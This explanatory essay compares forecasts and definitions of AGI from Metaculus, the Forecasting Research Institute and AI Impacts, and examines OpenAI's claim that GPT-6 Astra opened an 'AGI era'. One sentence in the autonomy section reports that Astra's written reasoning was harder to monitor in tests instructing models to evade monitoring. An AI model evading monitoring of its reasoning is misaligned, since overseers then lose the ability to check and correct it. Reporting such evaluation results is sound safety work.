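A forecasting site has to score its users' predictions, so someone must be able to determine whether AGI arrived before or after a particular date. ARC Prize, by contrast, has no deadline for deciding whether the gap between people and machines has closed.

Many published forecasts don't specify what would count as AGI. The October 2026 State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, included nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this prediction comes without a definition. Benaich grades himself strictly. He counted only two of the previous year's ten predictions as correct, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

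### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. It has two main questions about AGI. The older one opened in January 2020, and an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called its target AGI. The site now calls it "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single system must:

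- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a medal in a former contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a word such as "it" refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
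- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

All of this is meant to be easy for a typical university-educated person. The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem. This rules out combining four specialised programs. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote on it.

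The other question is about the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another forecasting site, uses the same criteria. They are harder, and only "some humans" have to be able to meet them. A single, unified system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
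- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions when it has suitable robotic hardware
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large exam set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer

Neither list requires a system to hold a job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, describes the harder list as both too strict and too loose. Robotics is behind other kinds of AI, so a system might do most remote work before it could build the car. A system could also meet every criterion and still be unable to manage a long project or have a new scientific idea.

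### A professional standard and a panel's verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

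- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, judged by how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Fixing the year keeps the standard from rising as professionals start to use AI. The word "every" makes the definition very demanding. A system that outperformed excellent lawyers and accountants but could do only 85% of an air traffic controller's non-physical tasks wouldn't qualify.

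Summaries can lose these details. Lee describes the threshold as 90% of non-physical work, which would allow a system to fail completely in a few occupations. A footnote in the institute's post describes a system that exceeds "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks, and doesn't mention cost. That is a higher standard of performance than the 90th percentile, but it doesn't cover every occupation.

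Panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so nobody has to run thousands of workplace tests to settle the question. This resembles the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, except that the institute has published its definition. The method can't become obsolete as an exam can, but it makes the answer partly a forecast of opinion. For example, a panelist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects her colleagues to take three years to accept it, should answer 2043.

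In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, then reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. But someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance might still expect almost no panelists to choose it, because they think it probably won't happen. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability directly.

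The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote 2050 without the condition, but the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That would put the unconditional median date at around 2057. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians from separate answers.

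### The same researchers, asked in two ways

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether the machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

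The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts randomly assigned some to the question about tasks and others to the question about occupations. The two groups should therefore have been about equally knowledgeable and optimistic, so a large difference between their answers almost certainly came from the questions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they can do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date for every occupation was 2164, more than a century after the date for every task.

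These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, and full automation shouldn't come later. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none had to notice the conflict.

One possible reason is that the people asked about full automation had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't.

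A newer survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, still found a large gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The researchers say it isn't clear why the answers differ so much, though the definitions and the way they asked the questions may both contribute.

Even a single date from these surveys depends on how analysts process the answers. Respondents give three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030. Analysts must then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgment, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

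### Comparing the dates

The table shows the most recent dates for each definition. The Metaculus dates are from its question list of 26 July 2026.

| Source | What has to happen | When people answered | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI: four tests | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system: four harder tests, including robotics | July 2026 | October 2032 |
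| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel majority agrees that AI meets the professional standard | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2098 |

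Wording probably explains most of the four-year difference between the Metaculus dates, since both come from users of the same site and one list of requirements is harder than the other. Wording also explains much of the difference between Metaculus and the other forecasts, since passing four tests is far easier than outperforming professionals in every desk job.

Task scope and cost limits can't explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a date eight years later than the researchers AI Impacts asked about every task. "Every task" includes physical work, and the machines have to be cheaper than people. The institute's definition should be easier to meet, because it leaves out physical work and allows a system to cost five times as much. Some of the gap may be the time a panel needs to agree, but the two groups probably also have different expectations.

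The few comparisons that use the same definition also suggest that forecasts depend on who makes them. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance that AI would meet the definition in Metaculus's harder question by 2048, which is much later than the site's users expect. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. The AI Impacts surveys probably have the opposite problem, because researchers at the leading companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents, and only about 10% of the people it invited in 2024 replied.

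A small poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 produced much earlier dates. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The definition doesn't mention cost or occupations, which probably helps explain the early dates, but the respondents had also seen nearly two more years of progress than those in the latest AI Impacts survey.

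Most of these groups have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. The researchers in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't fully checked it. The later dates in the table may therefore be too late, however the question is worded. But faster progress in mathematics doesn't tell us much about how long automating the last few occupations will take.

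### When precise criteria fail

The Loebner Prize had effectively disappeared by the time Metaculus made it a criterion. The organisers dropped the panel of judges for the 2019 contest, which was the last. Forecasters have to reconstruct the test from old records, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* does. In the earlier finals, each of four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool at least half the judges to win silver. A program that nobody could tell from a person would have a 50% chance with each judge, so it would still fail about 31% of the time, which makes it unclear what "reliably" passing the test would mean.

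Metaculus opened a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), in September 2021 and closed it as "Ambiguous" about a month later. A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), doesn't depend on the prize and had a median of May 2029 in October 2025. The median for weakly general AI, which requires passing the old Turing test and having three other abilities, was October 2027, so forecasters evidently expected the old test to be much easier.

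AI can also meet the criteria years apart. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests for weakly general AI as passed, with only the Atari game remaining: the Winograd test by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. However, these are three different models, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests. The Turing test result is also doubtful. In a study cited by a trader in Manifold's *AGI When?*, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. If Mollick meant this result, it is much weaker than fooling experienced judges for 25 minutes.

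Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) became 16 months later, moving from April 2027 to August 2028, even though AI had improved faster than most people expected. Over roughly the same period, the median for the harder question became earlier, moving from June 2033 to October 2032. Forecasters probably pushed back the date for weakly general AI because they doubt anyone will bother to train or test a leading model in the way the old criteria require, not because they have become more pessimistic about AI itself.

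The SAT criterion, for example, limits how many SAT exams a model may have seen in training. Language models learn from a large part of the internet, which includes many past exams. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader said they would bet that every current model had seen SAT questions in training, and that nobody would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. Another trader replied that the market's creator had clarified that he would rely on expert consensus instead of the strict criteria. That made the market easier to settle, but it also changed what people had bet on. Someone who had bet against weak AGI because of the SAT limit could now lose even if no model ever met it.

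A question can also resolve "yes" when few people would say that AGI has arrived. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system meeting the harder Metaculus criteria won't be general enough for the market's author to call it AGI. Only about seven people had traded, so this is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable because a system could build the model car and pass the exams without being able to learn a new skill on its own.

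Some forecasters now predict narrower milestones to avoid the problem of defining AGI. The AI Futures Project predicts when an "automated coder" will be able to take over coding at an AI company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi separates AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task, and gives the first a little under a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. These milestones are more specific than AGI, but they would be hard for outsiders to check because the work would happen inside the companies.

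## OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra opened the AGI era

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and some headlines reported that AGI had arrived. OpenAI made no such claim in its written announcement.

### What Brockman said

Brockman mostly gave a personal opinion. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that he also left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

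He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he now thought it had come in bits and pieces, but that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. If AGI came in pieces, though, the choice of a first model is somewhat arbitrary.

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that no contract depended on the term any more and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Without a contract that depended on the term, no expert panel had to check what he said about AGI.

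It isn't clear which definition of AGI the claim relied on. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compared it with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which is about paid work. The Next Web used OpenAI's other definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In the spring, Brockman had said he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026). Nobody can check whether Astra supplied the other 20 to 30% without knowing what it was.

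### Altman's remarks on the term

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Sources' *Trailer* gives the interview's release date as 1 September, two days before the launch.

His earlier statements about AGI were mixed. In January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to any of OpenAI's five stages, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. He later told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, he said he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still required many medium-sized breakthroughs (techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*, a copy of an item from The Verge).

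Altman was more enthusiastic at a preview of Astra for important customers. According to Axios (2026), he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". That sounds more like "innovators", the fourth of OpenAI's five stages, than the Charter's definition.

These remarks don't necessarily contradict each other, since someone can think a word is badly defined and still think that a machine roughly fits it. But talk of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions, as Fortune (2025) pointed out when Altman began to back away from the word in August 2025. Fortune also cited a Wired report that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress would make it harder to declare AGI later.

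### What the launch documents claimed

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and claims the best results yet in areas such as computer use, software engineering and science, but never calls it AGI. Business Standard also found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials, and Android Authority wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI.

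The post doesn't include a result for GDPval either, although that is OpenAI's own benchmark for comparing models with professionals. The post's results for other kinds of office work compare Astra only with other AI models:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0: using a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam: realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
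| AutomationBench: business processes across several applications | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% (Fable 5) |

Brockman's case for an AGI era relied heavily on computer use. Until recently, a company that wanted an AI system to work with its accounting software usually needed a programmer to connect the two. According to Franzen, Brockman argued that the need for such connections was holding AI back, and that an agent able to use a screen, keyboard and mouse could use any program that people can. This is a good argument for generality, because one skill lets the agent use thousands of programs, but it is a weaker argument for performance. A new employee can open every program on her computer without knowing how to do the accounts.

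The OSWorld result is also weaker evidence than it appears. It is a partial score, which presumably gives credit for unfinished tasks. If every task had ten steps and a system always got seven right, it would score 70% without finishing any of them. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access, which leaves out a lot of ordinary office work. Astra's clearest advantage was speed. It took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score was only 2.4 percentage points above Claude Opus 5's, so computer use alone is a poor reason to date the AGI era from Astra.

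AutomationBench is better evidence of a large improvement, because Astra scored more than twice as high as Sol. But Astra still scored only 41.4%. If that means it gets about 41 of every 100 processes right, a company would have to find and fix the other 59.

### Astra against seven definitions

Most of the definitions require tests for which there are no published results for Astra.

| What the definition requires | What evidence exists | What it shows | What is missing |
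|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: high autonomy, and outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Office and computer tests; Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval | Large gains on some work, but a lower GDPval rating than Sol | A comparison with professionals; physical work; most occupations |
| Google DeepMind's levels: reaching a set percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | No apparent rating of Astra by Google DeepMind | No basis for assigning a level | An agreed list of tasks, with results from skilled adults |
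| Cattell-Horn-Carroll score: 100 points across ten abilities | Published totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Nothing about Astra's total | The full set of tests, including recall after 48 hours without outside tools |
| Google DeepMind's faculties: a profile compared with a representative sample of adults | Published profiles only of imaginary systems | Nothing about Astra's profile | Tests of all ten faculties; a threshold for AGI, which the framework doesn't set |
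| Powerful AI: Amodei's six properties, including being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | New results on prime numbers; science benchmarks | Strong mathematics, but small gains on two life science and chemistry tests | Comparisons with leading scientists; tasks lasting weeks; laboratory work; the number of copies |
| Transformative AI: a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Launch tests of ability, not of effects | Nothing about the size of any change | Years of economic and social data, and a way to tell how much AI contributed |
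| ARC Prize's learning efficiency: acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | ARC-AGI-3 | Human-level efficiency in small, closed games with one of two harnesses | Other skills; an account of what Astra already knew |

### Where the evidence conflicts

Tests of similar work give very different results, which is a problem for the Charter's definition. Astra's AutomationBench score suggests a huge improvement over Sol, but Artificial Analysis rated it below Sol on its version of GDPval. Live Science reports that Astra also did worse than Sol in Artificial Analysis's tests of customer service and scientific programming. Both sets of results could be right, because filling in forms across five applications is different from writing a good market report, and a company might prefer Astra for the first and Sol for the second.

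"Most economically valuable work" covers both, but none of these results shows how much of that work Astra does better than people. OpenAI could have shown at least part of this by publishing a comparison of Astra with professionals on GDPval.

The Charter also requires a system to be "highly autonomous". According to Business Standard, Astra comes closer to this than any earlier OpenAI model. It can carry out many steps toward a goal, and in OpenAI's coding software it can ask a question while continuing with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. OpenAI trained it to wait for the user before making consequential decisions. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters she expected people to delegate more complex work while "directing the work at a much higher level", according to Franzen.

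In the Charter, "highly autonomous" could mean what a system is able to do alone or what it is allowed to do alone. The two readings could give different answers if, for example, Astra were able to prepare and send a tax return on its own but had to wait for permission to send it. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that told the models to try to evade monitoring, which is a good reason to keep a person involved even if Astra could finish the job alone.

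The evidence on powerful AI is just as uneven. Mathematicians suspect that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, like 11 and 13, but they can't prove it. For more than a decade, the best they could prove was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped bring it down to 186. Astra also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for more than 80 years.

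These results are close to what Amodei described when he wrote that powerful AI could prove unsolved theorems. He also listed biology, where Astra improved much less. On the life science benchmark LifeSciBench, Astra scored 60.3% and Sol 59.9%. On OpenAI's internal test of medicinal chemistry, Astra scored 49.3% and Sol 47.4%. Neither test compares Astra with Nobel Prize winners, so it could still be better than they are in biology. But the scores don't show an improvement in biology similar to the one in mathematics.

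GPT-6 Astra did not outperform other models on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

Published hallucination rates also make it hard to calculate Astra's Cattell-Horn-Carroll score. Four of the 100 points require a rate below 5% on factual questions. OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% for Astra, down from 12.2% for Sol, but this internal test appears to measure false statements about the model's own abilities, such as whether it can open a file, rather than factual errors such as the wrong date for a battle. On Artificial Analysis's test, Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol, according to Live Science.

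Astra's results on long documents are also mixed. Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8% on the longest version of a test that requires finding particular items in a huge amount of text. But Live Science reports that Astra did worse than Sol when Artificial Analysis tested reasoning across large documents, so being able to find the right clause in a contract evidently doesn't guarantee understanding how it affects the others.

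### Who accepted the claim

Jensen Huang was referring to Astra when he announced that AGI had arrived. His company, Nvidia, is a major partner of OpenAI and earns a great deal from the belief that AI is improving quickly. According to Business Standard, he had said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so by his own account Astra was not the first AGI.

Forrester also accepted that AGI had arrived, but only in its own, much weaker sense of "competent AGI".

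OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI as saying, "The story is: end of one era, start of another." The quote resembles Brockman's phrase, but it is probably about mathematics rather than AGI, since it appears in the section on scientific discovery, next to the results on prime numbers.

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, told Live Science that Astra reflected a fundamental change in how people will deal with AI, as models go from answering questions to pursuing complicated goals by themselves. He may well be right, but this change doesn't require AGI, since a much less capable agent could book someone's train tickets.

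### Who rejected it

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that researchers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

He would probably be proved right, because uneven abilities are common in AI systems. But a few such failures would rule out AGI only under a definition that requires every human ability, like the one Demis Hassabis prefers. The Charter and Google DeepMind's levels both use the word "most". A system that outperformed people at most paid work would meet the Charter's definition of AGI even if it couldn't follow a game of hide-and-seek.

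Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. She told Information Age that the Charter's definition puts productivity above qualities such as care and ethical judgement, and that "generally smarter than humans" is too vague to measure.

Johnson concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because there was "no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. Her objection is strong, but without a stable definition, we can't say that Astra isn't AGI either. Her argument instead supports the conclusion that Brockman's claim was too vague to confirm or refute.

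Two other critics, Stanford University doctoral researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, questioned the scores. They noticed that OpenAI had changed several results after the launch, including the hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back. According to Live Science, they blamed "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different instructions, software or computing power until the score looks as good as possible.

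The changes don't prove this, since companies also correct honest mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges in its footnotes that each score is the highest achieved at any effort setting, so someone who uses one setting for everything should expect somewhat worse results on average.

### How independent evaluators placed it

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. But Astra did not lead Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. At launch it scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol. Three Claude models scored higher, led by Fable 5.1 at 65.7. OpenAI's launch post includes these figures.

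The index is sensitive to the choice of tests. Astra had ranked fourth among the models OpenAI compared. Artificial Analysis soon revised the index, and on the new scale the same model scored 53 at its highest setting, which tied it with Fable 5.1 for first place in early September.

Astra did better on programming. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on a separate index for coding agents, at a lower cost. On the broader index, Astra scored almost the same as Sol but cost about 75% more per task, because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per unit of text.

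### After the launch

Calling Astra the start of the AGI era had no formal consequences, but classifying it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity did. That level means the model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The cybersecurity level has a written description and comes with safeguards, so people inside the company had specific abilities to test for and a reason to test for them.

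Within weeks, OpenAI abandoned its planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Altman had already told Axios that progress on safety would probably set the company's pace "from here on". GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models learn unfamiliar games, it beat the original GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman had suggested might be the first AGI.

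## Why no definition has won agreement

People looking at the same test results still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, partly because they want the term for different purposes. AI systems also combine abilities in ways that no person does, so tests that might once have given the same answer now conflict. Many of the people defining AGI stand to gain or lose from the answer, and no institution can overrule them.

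### Different purposes

These definitions were written for different purposes, and one definition was never likely to suit all of them. OpenAI wrote its Charter to describe a mission, and Google DeepMind designed its levels as a scale for research. Karnofsky needed a way to decide which risks deserved money, and Metaculus needed a question it could score.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the required tasks or only be able to learn them. It also sorts them by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do. Together these distinctions give eight kinds of definition, which can differ further in their human baseline and pass mark.

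Some of these choices depend on values. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) point out that "intelligence", like "health", involves a judgement about which abilities are desirable. A nurse and an investor may want different things from AI, and no experiment will show which of them is right.

Different purposes explain why there are so many definitions of AGI, but not why people argue over them. People can use a word for different purposes without disagreeing. A fire brigade might call a building tall if its ladders can't reach the roof, and an airport might call it tall if planes have to avoid it, but neither has to persuade the other. People with the same purpose also disagree about AGI. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded the same laboratory, yet Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what most people can do, while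 Hassabis's AGI has to match Einstein and Picasso.

### Abilities that no longer come together

Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Many adults can do all five, so it was natural to list them together. Today's language models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but they can't grease a car without a capable robot. People who care most about language will therefore judge these models differently from people who care most about manual work.

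When a person passes a law exam, people assume she can also do many related things that weren't on it. In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn that this assumption fails for a model whose developers tuned it to the exam, because such a model can pass without being qualified to practise law.

Uneven progress has also changed the definitions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and then doing whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

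This explanation fits the timing of the dispute. Hardly anyone argued that a pocket calculator or Deep Blue was AGI, because they failed almost every definition. The argument became much more serious in 2023, when chatbots began to meet some definitions and fail others. But this can't be what first caused the disagreement, because Gubrud's definition and the one in Goertzel's book had already described different machines.

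The contrast with people isn't perfect either, because in one respect a model's abilities are more closely tied together than a person's. Musser notes that some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics and play chess. According to Agüera y Arcas, language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in language models.

### Money and reputations

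A company can have a strong incentive to announce AGI. The announcement may attract customers, investors and skilled staff, and investors who have already funded the promise of AGI may lose patience if it never arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in 2025 in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. OpenAI's incentive was unusually direct under its old contract with Microsoft, because declaring AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights.

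Critics have interests too. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that some reject claims of AGI because they are committed to a rival method, want people to remain special, or fear the economic consequences. Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, has long promoted AI that learns an internal model of how the world works, and their paper recommends this approach for reaching the new goal it proposes for the field. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which sells the kind of model he calls AGI. Having these interests does not mean that any of them is wrong.

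Money doesn't seem to be the main cause of the dispute. The payments between Microsoft and OpenAI stopped depending on AGI in April 2026, but the dispute flared up again in September. Philosophers with no obvious financial stake also disagree strongly. Interests probably affect when people claim AGI has been achieved and which definition they choose, but only because the term is vague.

### Who could settle it

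AI researchers have no organisation with the authority to settle the definition of "AGI" by a vote, as the International Astronomical Union did for "planet" in 2006. That definition excluded Pluto and annoyed many people, but the Union had the authority to adopt it.

ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, give an official definition of AGI in a standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC (2022). The definition, as quoted in Loterre's online vocabulary (*artificial general intelligence*), covers any AI that can handle "a broad range of tasks" at a "satisfactory" level. According to a note, people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do "all tasks that a human can perform".

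The two senses set very different requirements. A chatbot that helps a student with essays, recipes and Spanish homework arguably meets the first, but no system is close to meeting the second. The word "satisfactory" also doesn't specify who has to be satisfied. The standard has been available since July 2022, but the main disputes about AGI have continued without reference to it, so an official definition evidently isn't enough to produce agreement when nobody has to use it.

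Lawmakers have used the term without defining it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defence law, orders the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The committee's work includes making policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and studying whether adversaries are trying to build AGI. The section uses the term four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

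An earlier U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2604*, did define AGI. Its definition was broad, according to the bill-tracking site ModernAction, covering AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The bill, which Senator Rounds introduced in July 2025, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The law that passed has the same reporting deadline but calls its body the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee".

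A vague term does little harm to a committee that only has to study a subject, because its members can consider several meanings. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point to other problems with this committee: it has no staff or budget of its own, and they had found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that it existed.

If a law banned or licensed AGI, a company could go to court and argue that its system wasn't covered. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible". Congress could settle what a particular law covers by choosing one definition, but other people could still use the term differently.

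### The view that AGI is already here

Some researchers think the argument has gone on too long because AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the chatbots of 2023 qualified because they were general in five ways. The models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sound as well as text, use dozens of languages, and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had trained them to do.

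They considered the last of these especially important. As an example, they invented the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "black" and "white". A model can read that definition and look for other pairs, even though no engineer prepared it for the task. Older AI systems could do only the jobs their designers had planned.

Agüera y Arcas has since gone further. He told Musser that predicting the next word well requires so much knowledge of the world that this seemingly narrow task leads to an open-ended range of abilities. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do almost everything else.

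Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the 2023 models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Today's computers are far faster and more reliable, but people still recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for many jobs. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also reject the idea that AGI must work in a particular way, for example by manipulating symbols according to rules of logic. They argue that how a system is built shouldn't count against it if it passes a well-made test.

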